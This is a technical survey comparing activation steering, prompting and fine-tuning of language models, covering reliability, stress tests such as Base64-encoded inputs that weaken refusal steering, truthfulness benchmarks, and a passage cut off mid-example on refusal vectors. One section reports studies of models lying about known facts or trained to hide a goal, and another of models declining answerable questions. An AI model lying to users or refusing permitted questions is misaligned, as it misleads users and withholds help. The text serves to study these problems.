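### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when an edit to a token already in the input can replace a token added to the prompt. Let aⱼ be the weight that the query q gives to an earlier token j in one attention head. The head's output is the weighted average of the tokens' values:

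o = (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ) / (Σⱼ aⱼ)

Suppose the input ends with token t, and a developer adds one prompt token p after it. Together the two tokens contribute aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ to the numerator and aₜ + aₚ to the denominator. Steering can produce the same output without p if it changes t so that

- its weight becomes aₜ + aₚ
- its value becomes (aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

For example, let t have a weight of 1 and a value of (0, 4), and let p have a weight of 3 and a value of (4, 0). The edited token needs a weight of 4 and a value of (3, 1). If one other token has a weight of 4 and a value of (1, 1), the output is (16, 8) / 8 = (2, 1) with either the added prompt token or the edited token.

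Zhu and Zhu prove that the following vector, added to t's activation, makes both changes:

r = (aₚ / (aₜ + aₚ)) (hₚ − hₜ) + cz

The first term moves t's value the right fraction of the way toward p's, three quarters in the example. The direction z changes t's weight without changing its value, and c scales z to give the correct weight. In the example, the weight must rise from 1 to 4, so its logarithm must rise by 1.386. The first term contributes 0.824 and cz contributes the remaining 0.562. The theorem requires only that a suitable z exists.

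The proof assumes that the query and all other tokens' activations are the same under prompting and steering. In a real model, an edit at one layer changes both in later layers. The proof also covers only a single head, and different heads may need edits that conflict. It therefore does not establish that steering one token can reproduce a prompt's effect on a whole answer.

The vector r is also built for one query, but each new token has a different query. Zhu and Zhu show that the match remains exact if the new query differs from the original only in directions perpendicular to two vectors: the difference between the keys of p and t, and the change that r makes to t's key. For any other query, the error is at most proportional to its distance from this set of matching queries. Longer prompts add more keys, which usually shrinks the set. Consistent with this, errors in the real attention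 computation of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, were very small for queries in the set and grew with distance from it and with the number of tokens.

Prefix Steering uses the timing suggested by this analysis but not r. It adds an ordinary DiffMean vector at the last prompt token, and sometimes at the next few tokens, then stops. DiffMean vectors pointed partly in the same direction as r in OLMo 3 7B, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works. The method also differs from PrOSV. In discussing PrOSV, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* argues that DiffMean vectors cannot simply be reused at a few prompt tokens, because the best directions differ and the strength needs a new search. Zhu and Zhu did search for a strength, and they steered toward broader targets than most *AxBench* concepts.

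The experiments covered one-token and five-token edits on Qwen 3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion weights and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five targets were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a math problem, in a box or in plain text. Capability meant accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three targets and on the math problems for the two formats. The edits used either simple addition of the steering vector or COAST, the method from *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, which keeps the activation's length and turns it toward the vector while limiting changes in other directions.

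The short edits often kept much of the control that steering at every token achieved and lost less accuracy, though steering at every token sometimes gave stronger control. On OLMo 3 7B, five-token edits gave more control than one-token edits but generally preserved less accuracy. Several methods that gradually reduce the steering strength or adapt it to the activation achieved more control than the short edits, but none consistently did better on both control and accuracy.

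The effect on refusals may occur simply because a refusal is the natural way to continue once the model has written "Sorry". That cannot fully explain the results on answer formats, where the edit influenced a line the model wrote after all its reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the edit creates a lasting internal state or the generated text carries the effect forward.

In a comparison of Prefix Steering with prompts, prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering had stronger control on refusals and plain-text answers. Models may put math answers in boxes by default, which a request for plain text has to override. But the prompts were only one or two sentences long, such as "Respond politely and respectfully", and were not tuned. Simple addition could use 50 tuning examples to choose among 36 combinations of layer and strength. A better prompt might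 have reduced steering's lead on refusals and plain text.

### Editing fewer numbers

Feng and colleagues kept the number of tokens the same and reduced the number of entries that steering changes. When a layer multiplies an activation x by a weight matrix W, the result is

Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where wᵢ is a column of W. Each entry xᵢ controls how much of its own column the layer adds. Some columns help the model produce the right answer and others favor wrong or irrelevant words, so a vector that changes every entry strengthens both kinds.

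On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 70.5% correctly without steering and 73.7% with SADI, a method that adapts its edit to the activation. Changing a single entry in one attention head raised accuracy to 74.5%, while changing some other entries lowered it. That was the best result from about 32 entries tried in that head, so luck may account for part of the gain.

Their method, AUSteer, compares pairs of texts, one with a good answer and one with a bad answer. For each entry, it counts how often the value is higher in the good text and how often it is lower, and it selects at most 100 of the most consistent entries in the whole model. It then multiplies each one:

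xᵢ → (1 + γᵢ) xᵢ

If the value is higher in the good text in 80 of 100 pairs, γᵢ is 0.8 times the overall strength, and if it is lower in 90 of 100, γᵢ is −0.9 times the strength. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, the edit is proportional to xᵢ, so it barely changes entries near zero.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on five tests of common sense and mathematics. AUSteer has one version for attention heads and one for feed-forward networks.

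| Model | No steering | CAA | SADI | AUSteer, attention | AUSteer, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.6 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

AUSteer beat the other steering methods on average, even though it makes a smaller edit than CAA, which changes about 4,000 numbers per token in these models. The main experiments have no prompt baseline, so a written instruction might have produced similar gains. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy on the tasks they were steering toward, which doesn't test whether a smaller edit does less harm to unrelated abilities. The closest evidence is human ratings of text quality, where AUSteer scored only 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than SADI on a five-point scale.

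## How the methods behave on new kinds of input

Developers build steering vectors, prompts and fine-tuned models from a limited set of examples, but users can write anything. An input is out-of-distribution if the examples included nothing of its kind. Researchers use the term for three distinct kinds of change: a new system or user prompt around the same sort of question, a new topic or format, and deliberate stress such as garbled text or contradictory instructions.

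A steering vector adds the same numbers to the model's activations for every input, although later layers may respond to them differently. With a prompt, the model works out at every token how the added words apply to the new text. How well it does this depends on how broadly it learned to follow instructions during instruction tuning. A fine-tuned model uses its changed weights on every input, but the effect of the change varies. With LoRA, the trained part adds BAx to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input. If A is the row (1, 0) and B is the column (2, 1), the input (3, 1) receives an addition of (6, 3) and the input (0, 4) receives nothing. An unfamiliar input may therefore receive a much smaller or larger addition than the training examples did.

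### Questions that move the wrong way

Steering can be unreliable even on the kind of question used to compute the vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the sets come from the Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions a language model wrote about opinions and personality traits. For each set, they computed a CAA vector from some of the questions and applied it to others, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

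For each question, they subtracted the logit of the opposite answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behavior. They did this at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability. If the logit difference is −1 at a strength of −1, 0.5 at 0 and 2 at 1, the slope is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector pushes the answer away from the behavior.

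A positive average slope can hide negative slopes on individual questions. If half the questions have a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 0.5, and anyone who looks only at the average will conclude that the vector works. In several of the 40 sets, almost half the questions had a negative slope.

Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues balanced the training questions so that the wanted answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No, but some vectors still worked much better with one label than with the other. The corrigibility vector, for instance, worked better when the wanted answer was B. In other sets the labels explained little, and most of the variation remained unexplained. Prompts may also shift some answers the wrong way, but the study measured only steering, so it can't show whether prompts are more reliable.

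### Predicting which vectors are reliable

Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs of unreliable steering in the activations used to compute a vector. It tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions from the same collection, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per set. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across sets.

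One warning sign is poor separability. Draw a line through the mean activation with the behavior and the mean activation without it, and find each activation's position along that line. Separability is then

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²) / 2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average positions of the two groups and s⁺² and s⁻² are their variances.

Suppose the activations with a behavior lie at 3 and 5, and those without it at −1 and 1. The means are 4 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, so d′, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, is 4. The steering vector adds 4, which moves −1 to 3 and 1 to 5, so both activations cross the midpoint between the means, 2. For another behavior, the activations lie at 0 and 8 with the behavior and at −4 and 4 without it. The means are the same, but both standard deviations are 4, so d′ is 1. The steering vector still adds 4, but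 neither activation crosses the midpoint, because −4 moves only to 0 and 4 was already past it.

Braun also measured how well the training pairs agree, using the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. For example, differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a similarity of 0.95 to that average. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), and each has a similarity of only 0.32, because most of their length cancels out in the average. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the sets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest sets.

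Both measures correlated with the average effect of steering and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way, so a developer could compute them before testing a vector. Improving the agreement may not improve the vector, though. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or five worked examples. When the prompt had instructions and no answer letter, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs were usually enough for a stable vector. But no kind of prompt gave clearly better steering than the others, and 29% to 43% of the test questions still moved the wrong way.

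Braun concludes that some behaviors don't correspond to a single direction and need a more flexible edit than adding a vector. That is plausible, but the test questions all used the plain multiple-choice format, which may have favored vectors computed from that format. The thesis also tested only new questions from the same sets, so it is unclear whether either measure can predict failure on other kinds of input.

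### Changing the surrounding prompt

A steering vector and a fine-tuned model's weights stay the same when the surrounding prompt changes. An instruction in the system prompt may also remain, but it competes with any instructions in the new text.

Tan and colleagues computed vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them to questions with an added instruction to show more or less of the behavior. In a harder test, they computed a vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behavior and applied it where the user's message discouraged it, and the other way round. They divided the transferred vector's slope under the new prompt by the slope of a vector computed under that prompt. If the first slope is 0.6 and the second is 0.8, the ratio is 0.75.

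Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually worked under the new one too. Across sets, the correlation between the slopes under the two prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average under the new prompt, particularly on Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though the correlation was weak. This is inconvenient for developers, who mostly want steering to produce behavior the model doesn't normally show.

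The drop also suggests that the formula by Bigelow and colleagues does not extend to written instructions, at least not exactly. In that formula, each unit of steering strength adds a fixed amount to the log odds, so the slope would be the same under every prompt.

Prompting also had trouble with conflicting text in the RePS experiments. Those experiments and the ones by Tan and colleagues used different models and behaviors, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking of the methods.

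### From multiple choice to ordinary questions

An instruction to be honest applies whether or not a question has lettered options. A steering vector computed from the model's activations at the answer letters A and B may not work as well on questions without lettered options. A model fine-tuned to answer with letters could have the same problem, because its training never rewarded honest answers written as paragraphs.

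Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested how well steering vectors carry over to new kinds of input. They computed CAA vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B Instruct from Model-Written Evaluations questions. On held-out questions of the same type, the vectors made the target behavior more common at strengths up to about 2 on the 8B model and 6 on the 70B model.

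For the out-of-distribution test, the language model DeepSeek R1 wrote 540 questions about nine behaviors, such as extraversion, political bias and power-seeking. Half asked the model being tested to choose between two options described in ordinary sentences. The other half were open-ended questions, such as whether leaders should make decisions alone in a crisis or rely on their team. Llama 3 70B Instruct rated each answer for the behavior and for coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings.

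The vectors made no obvious difference on either half, with at most a faint upward trend between strengths of −2 and 2. They also failed on questions with two options, so the length and freedom of the answers can't be the only reason they failed.

However, the test may have missed some effects. The results are averages over nine behaviors, which could hide success on one or two. The product of the ratings can also fall even when the behavior gets stronger. For example, if the rating for the behavior rises from 5 to 6 and coherence falls from 10 to 8, the product falls from 50 to 48. Hao and colleagues didn't check the judge against human ratings, and the questions didn't come from real users.

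Vectors computed from free text can work on free text, as they did for sentiment in summaries and for general intents on SteerEval. Hao and colleagues may therefore have gotten poor results because they computed their vectors from one kind of text and applied them to another. Consistent with this, a second kind of vector in their study, computed from one pair of written descriptions of the behavior and its opposite, transferred poorly to the multiple-choice questions.

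A vector also carries unrelated content from its training examples into every new task. At a strength of 2, vectors computed from a single example lowered scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, by 31% on the 8B model and 60% on the 70B model. Using more examples averages out much of this noise. With 89 examples, the 8B model's score rose by 4% and the 70B model's fell by 8%. The 70B model wrote coherent text at higher strengths than the 8B model but lost more on MMLU, so coherent text doesn't guarantee that other abilities are intact.

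### Stress tests at a fixed strength

Ding and colleagues' benchmark, *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tests whether steering still works after deliberate changes to the input, with the steering strength held fixed. Its eight sets of multiple-choice questions cover coordination with other AI systems, corrigibility, hallucination, preference for immediate rewards, refusal, self-awareness, survival instinct, and choosing one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor who has already guessed the player's choice.

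To choose the strength for each method and model, Ding and colleagues computed the average probability of the wanted answer on each set's calibration questions and took the strength that maximized a fixed quantile of these averages. This way, a strength can't be chosen just because it does very well on one set. If the quantile is the median, for example, a strength that gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 on three sets is chosen over one that gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, although the two have the same mean. For CAA, the procedure chose a strength of 1 on all four models in the table below.

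They then kept the strength and layer fixed for six stress tests:

- computing the vector from only a small part of the training pairs, which changes the vector and not the input
- putting a description of a role and an evaluation scenario before the question
- adding a rule that the model must always take the side of humans and never coordinate with other AI systems
- labeling the options 1 and 2 in place of A and B
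- translating the question into Chinese
- encoding the question in Base64, a scheme that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

For each test, the table gives the probability of the wanted answer under stress divided by its probability without stress. The results are for CAA vectors on refusal, the only behavior with results for all six tests.

| Stress test | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
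|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few training pairs (10%) | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Role | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Conflicting rule | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Numbered options | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Chinese | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.03 |
| Base64 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Changing the labels or the role had little effect or raised the probability. The conflicting rule lowered it by about a sixth on three models, and Base64 lowered it by a sixth to a third. Ding and colleagues call a method robust if its ratio never falls below 0.8. They tested CAA and ITI this way in eight combinations of model and method, and only CAA on Gemma was robust.

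Gemma passed mostly because its probability of refusing was low to begin with. It was 0.58 with steering and 0.48 under Base64, about what guessing between two options would give. Llama 2 7B Chat fell from 0.77 to 0.51, also close to guessing, and failed. A vector that worked well to begin with therefore gets a worse ratio for a similar result under Base64.

The Base64 result may be weak evidence about steering, because a model that can't decode the question has to guess with or without a vector. Ding and colleagues also measured how consistently steering with ITI shifted the later activations in Llama 2 13B Chat. Under Base64, the average cosine similarity between each question's shift and the mean shift rose from 0.60 to 0.91, even though control disappeared. The vector apparently still changed the activations, but the model could no longer connect the change to the right option.

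The stress results leave out the unsteered model, so the smaller drops are hard to interpret too. On Llama 2 7B Chat, steering raised the probability of refusing from 0.65 to 0.77, and adding the conflicting rule lowered it to 0.63. The vector kept its full effect of 0.12 if the rule alone would have lowered the unsteered probability to 0.51, but it had no effect left if the rule alone would have lowered that probability to 0.63.

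The benchmark also sets requirements for steering without stress. The wanted answer must have an average probability of at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's, and the effect must be stable across questions. All eight combinations failed on refusal, some of them narrowly. CAA met the separate limit on lost capability on all four models, while ITI met it on none. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the published table has identical numbers for hallucination and corrigibility in every row, so the rise from 58% to 84% that Ding and colleagues report for hallucination may belong to corrigibility.

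Ding and colleagues did not test prompting or fine-tuning this way. A system prompt that asks for refusals would have faced the same conflicting rule, and it might have lost either more or less than the vector did.

Hao and colleagues ran a more targeted test, using an optimization algorithm to search for inputs that reverse a steered answer. The algorithm found some, but they were odd strings with misspellings and stray symbols that a user is unlikely to type by chance.

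### The missing comparison

None of the studies discussed here measures how well steering, prompting and fine-tuning each hold up under the same shift in input. *AxBench* scores all three, but only on one kind of request. The PrOSV experiments come closer for prompting and steering, because they cover both short requests and long arithmetic prompts.

The missing experiment would start with one set of behaviors and one set of training answers, from which researchers compute the vector and fine-tune the model. They would write and select the prompt with an equal search budget, then freeze all three. Each method would face the original kind of question, a changed system prompt, free-text questions, a translation and a contradictory instruction. The uncontrolled model would face them too, so that the researchers could compute

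share of effect kept = (controlled − uncontrolled, new input) / (controlled − uncontrolled, original input)

Suppose a prompt raises the probability of refusing from 0.60 to 0.90 on the original questions and from 0.50 to 0.70 on translated ones. Its effect falls from 0.30 to 0.20, so it keeps 67% of it. A steering vector that raises the same starting probabilities to 0.75 and 0.64 keeps 93% of its effect, which falls from 0.15 to 0.14. The vector's effect is more stable, but the prompt still produces more refusals on both kinds of question, so a study would have to report the refusal probabilities as well as the percentage of the effect kept.

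A comparison of the methods should also count the questions on which each one shifts the model away from the intended behavior. Steering vectors do this on a third of questions, which is a high share, but without the same count for prompts and fine-tuned models, a developer can't tell whether switching methods would lower it.

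## Truthfulness and hallucination

Researchers have used prompting, fine-tuning and steering to try to make language models state fewer falsehoods. How the methods compare depends a good deal on how a test scores answers such as "I don't know".

### What TruthfulQA measures

Most of these comparisons use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote because some people would answer them falsely. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. They call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model is likely to give because its training text contains it. They selected 437 of the questions by discarding any that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the score is a poor measure of how often a model errs on ordinary questions.

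Inventing a detail is a different kind of error from repeating a misconception. If a user asks who directed a film that doesn't exist, any name the model gives is made up. Researchers usually call this hallucination, though some use the word for any confident falsehood. The best reply is to abstain by saying that the film is unfamiliar. Abstaining on the knuckle question would also avoid a falsehood, but it would withhold an answer that the model may be able to give.

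TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "I don't know" to all 817 questions scores 100%. To detect such evasion, Lin and colleagues also score whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. Later papers usually report the product of the two rates, which is 0% for this model.

The product of the truthfulness and informativeness scores can still overstate how well a cautious model performs. Suppose an unsteered model gives an informative answer to every question and is right 40% of the time. Vector A changes 30 of every 100 answers from false to true, and vector B changes the same 30 to "I don't know".

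| Model | Truthful | Informative | Product | Both truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Vector A | 70% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Vector B | 70% | 70% | 49% | 40% |

Vector B produces no additional true information, yet the product of its truthful and informative rates rises by 9 points. Lin and colleagues' original results contain a similar case. With a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. All its false answers were informative, so the product of its truthful and informative rates is about 37%. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of questions and both truthful and informative on 87%. The choice of prompt significantly changed GPT-3's truthfulness but not its share of answers that were both truthful and informative.

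### Inference-Time Intervention

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), an early steering method, was designed to make language models more truthful. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) started from the finding that a classifier reading the activations of LLaMA 7B, a base model, could separate true from false answers with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. They took this as a sign that the model had information it wasn't using.

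Li and colleagues first joined each TruthfulQA question to each of its true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs to predict whether the answer was true, and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance. The best, for a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.

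For each of these heads, they computed the direction θ from the mean output on false answers to the mean output on true ones, and the standard deviation s of the outputs along it. While the model writes, ITI changes the head's output x at every new token:

x → x + αsθ

The factor s makes the shift larger in heads whose output normally varies more. At the chosen strength, α = 15, the shift is 3 units in a head with s = 0.2 and 1.5 units in one with s = 0.1. Li and colleagues also tried shifting along the probe's weights instead of the mean difference. On the product of truthfulness and informativeness, the mean difference scored 42.3%, the probe weights 34.8%, a random direction 31.2% and the unsteered model 30.5%.

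"Inference-Time Intervention: Eliciting Truthful Answers from a Language Model" compares its method, ITI, with few-shot prompting and with fine-tuning all of the weights, giving each method 5% of the questions. Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives a true reference answer a higher probability than any false one.

| Method | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple-choice accuracy |
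|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% |

ITI and few-shot prompting tied on truthfulness, but prompting had the higher product of truthfulness and informativeness because nearly all of its answers were informative. Dividing the product by truthfulness gives an informativeness of about 97% without control, 89% with ITI and 77% after fine-tuning.

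ITI improved on the unsteered model even under the least favorable assumption, that every uninformative answer was truthful. In that case, 49.1 − 11.4 = 37.7% of ITI's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with at most 31.6% for the unsteered model. The same calculation for fine-tuning gives about 24%, so fine-tuning may only have made the model more evasive. But the fine-tuning used 5% of the benchmark, about 40 questions, which is very little for training seven billion weights.

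ITI did much better on Alpaca and Vicuna, which other groups had made by instruction-tuning LLaMA 7B. The product of truthfulness and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% on Vicuna. Vicuna's truthfulness alone rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the product rose less because informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%. Li and colleagues did not compare these gains with those from a prompt, although both models can follow written instructions.

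All these vectors came from TruthfulQA questions. Lin and colleagues designed the test for models that have seen none of its questions, and suspected that few-shot scores would overstate truthfulness on real tasks. The same objection applies to ITI. Li and colleagues did test the vectors on other datasets, again by comparing the probabilities of true and false answers. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on the quiz questions of TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. By contrast, Ding and colleagues later found that ITI reduced the general ability of newer models too much to pass their test.

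### Later steering methods on the same benchmark

Newer papers also report gains on free-form answers when scores account for informativeness as well as truthfulness. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) adjusts the edit as the computation moves through the layers. On Llama 3 8B, it raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness by about 17%, and more than 96% of answers stayed informative. Several competing steering methods gained truthfulness at the expense of informativeness. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports gains on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but it used only 81 questions for both computing and testing its vectors. Neither result includes a comparison with a prompt that asks for accuracy.

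Fine-tuning can produce the "I don't know" problem. LoFiT trains edits to selected attention heads, and in one result listed in *REAL* (2025), 67.7% of its answers were truthful but only 18.7% were informative, for a product of 12.7%.

On multiple-choice tests, the gains vary a lot by model. On Ding and colleagues' hallucination questions, CAA raised the share of intended answers from 72% to 88% on Gemma 7B but only from 52% to 56% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

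### Prompts that ask for accuracy or caution

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare et al., 2025) compared a written instruction with five kinds of steering vector on Llama 3 8B Instruct, choosing each vector's layer and strength on separate validation questions. On question-answering tasks, the model succeeded 59.0% of the time without control and 62.5% with the instruction. The vectors scored between 52.0% and 59.0%, and a random vector scored 53.5%. The margins of error are about 7 points, so the instruction's lead is uncertain, but none of the vectors scored higher than the model without control.

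A prompt can also make a model too cautious. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instructed OpenAI's models to abstain when they lacked evidence. On 50 test items, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The study's second test uses 100 TruthfulQA questions with no supporting text and counts abstaining as correct on all of them. A model that always abstains would get a perfect score, so the test measures whether a model follows the instruction, not whether it can judge when to answer.

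Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, used steering instead to make LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, which answers questions about images, abstain when the evidence is insufficient. Their method uses SAE features that were more active when the model had correctly abstained, and others that were more active when it had answered correctly. It adds the directions of the former and subtracts those of the latter:

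h → h + g · α(v₁ − v₂)

v₁ is the sum of the abstention directions and v₂ is the sum of the answering directions. The factor g ranges from 0 to 1 and grows with the activity of the abstention features on the current question, so the edit is weak when those features are barely active. The edit applies only to the prompt's tokens.

Steering with one abstention signal doesn't cover every reason for not answering. On one benchmark of unanswerable image questions, steering balanced answering and abstaining better than methods that discard answers with low estimated confidence, but it worked less well when the correct option was missing from a multiple-choice list. In a text-only test on Qwen 3.5 2B, steering helped more with unanswerable math problems than with questions that require combining several facts.

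### Fine-tuning toward steered activations

Adding the same caution vector for every question pushes the model toward "I don't know", even when it can answer. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, avoid this by fine-tuning the model on steered activations. They ask the model each question ten times, and label the question known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. They then compute DiffMean vectors between the two groups from the activation at each question's last token. The training target is this activation plus a vector toward "unknown" for unknown questions, or plus the opposite vector for known ones. Training adjusts part of one layer until its output is close to these targets, and afterward no vector is needed.

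The table compares CASAL with three standard training methods: supervised fine-tuning, DPO (a form of preference training) and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning). The hallucination rate is the share of unknown questions that the model answers anyway. The refusal rate and accuracy are measured on known questions. All figures come from data held out from training.

| Method | TriviaQA: hallucination | TriviaQA: refusal | TriviaQA: accuracy | PopQA: hallucination | PopQA: refusal | PopQA: accuracy |
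|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% | 24.0% | 20.9% | 85.7% |
| DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 84.0% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% | 24.2% | 21.1% | 81.0% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |

CASAL hallucinated slightly less than the other methods on both datasets. It also refused fewer known questions on TriviaQA and roughly tied with supervised fine-tuning on PopQA. Refusals and accuracy add up to more than 100% in some rows, so accuracy apparently covers only the questions that the model chose to answer. If so, the added refusals lowered the share of known TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly from 88% to 80% with CASAL and to between 71% and 77% with the other methods.

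Yang, Qiu and colleagues also report that CASAL trained on TriviaQA lowered hallucination on another dataset, EntityQA, from 50.7% to 11.7%. The size of that drop is doubtful, because the starting hallucination and accuracy figures for EntityQA are identical to those for TriviaQA, and another table gives a different accuracy for EntityQA. In a separate comparison, CAA reduced hallucination about as much as CASAL but lowered accuracy on known questions. The baselines in that comparison did not include an abstention prompt.

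### Lying about known facts

A model can also give a false answer to a question it answers correctly in another context. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Claude models at Anthropic, and is one of the few comparisons of steering, prompting and fine-tuning on large commercial models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, answered some multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user hinted at a harmful purpose, but correctly when the user asked them neutrally. Other test models had received extra training to lie about a hidden goal or instruction.

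Across five such settings, an average of 27% of responses were honest at first. Fine-tuning on honest replies to unrelated questions raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. In the hidden-goal setting, fine-tuning reached 36% and prompting only 10%. A steering vector for honesty also helped, but less than simple prompting and fine-tuning did. Wang and colleagues computed the vector from a single pair of conversations and tried only a few strengths at one middle layer, so a better vector might have come closer.

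Two other studies make the gains from prompting and fine-tuning harder to interpret. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that a system prompt asking for honesty and a trained edit to the model's internal representations both reduced lying under pressure, but neither stopped it. It scored honesty in this test as one minus the probability of lying, so evasive answers counted as honest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested Qwen 3 models that give false answers on censored topics. It found that fine-tuning on Alpaca data, which contains ordinary instructions unrelated to honesty, also produced high honesty scores. When DeepSeek rewrote the answers in that data, the gain mostly disappeared. Some of the apparent effect of honesty training may therefore come from the opinions and facts in the training answers.

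### Knowledge, answers and caution

With a fixed steering vector, the developer adds the same few thousand numbers for every question, so the vector can't contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. When a steered model correctly answers a question it gets wrong without steering, the facts must already be in the weights or the prompt. Fine-tuning on correct answers can add facts to the weights, and a prompt can include the facts itself.

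ITI's results fit this account. It raised the truthfulness of LLaMA's written answers by 17.5 points but left multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged, at 25.9% compared with 25.7% without it. The vector apparently did little to change which reference answers the model ranked highest. Part of the improvement must be more than a rise in uninformative answers, since at least 6 points remain after the strictest correction for them. The rest may come from caution, since Li and colleagues found that "I have no comment" became more common as they raised the strength. Some of the true reference answers in TruthfulQA are themselves "I have no comment", so the truthful direction may partly be a direction for declining to answer.

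Other edits change caution more directly. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) steered with an SAE feature for unknown entities on 400 questions about songs, movies and other subjects. Abstentions rose from 132 to 316, with 197 answers turning into abstentions and 13 abstentions turning into answers. A simpler rule based on set phrases gave a count of 369 abstentions for the same steered answers. At least 53 answers therefore sounded like refusals but were not classed as abstentions, for example because they also contained a substantive answer.

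Prompts can have the same effect, as they did on GPT-3 and GPT-4o. A fair test of any of the three methods would score known and unknown questions separately. It would also count how many false answers became true, how many became abstentions, and how many correct answers the model stopped giving.

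## Refusal and harm avoidance

A method for making a model refuse harmful requests can fail by letting it answer some of them or by making it refuse harmless ones, so a comparison needs both error rates. Ding and colleagues found that with ITI, Gemma 7B picked the refusing option on 74% of multiple-choice questions, up from 32%, but they report no separate rate for harmless requests.

### The effect of a refusal vector on harmless requests

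Developers usually compute a refusal vector with DiffMean, which subtracts the mean last-token activation on prompts the model answers from the mean on prompts it refuses, as *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes. Adding this vector pushes the model toward refusing every request.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation's position along this direction is above 5. Four harmful requests lie at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and four harmless ones at −2, 0, 2 and 4.

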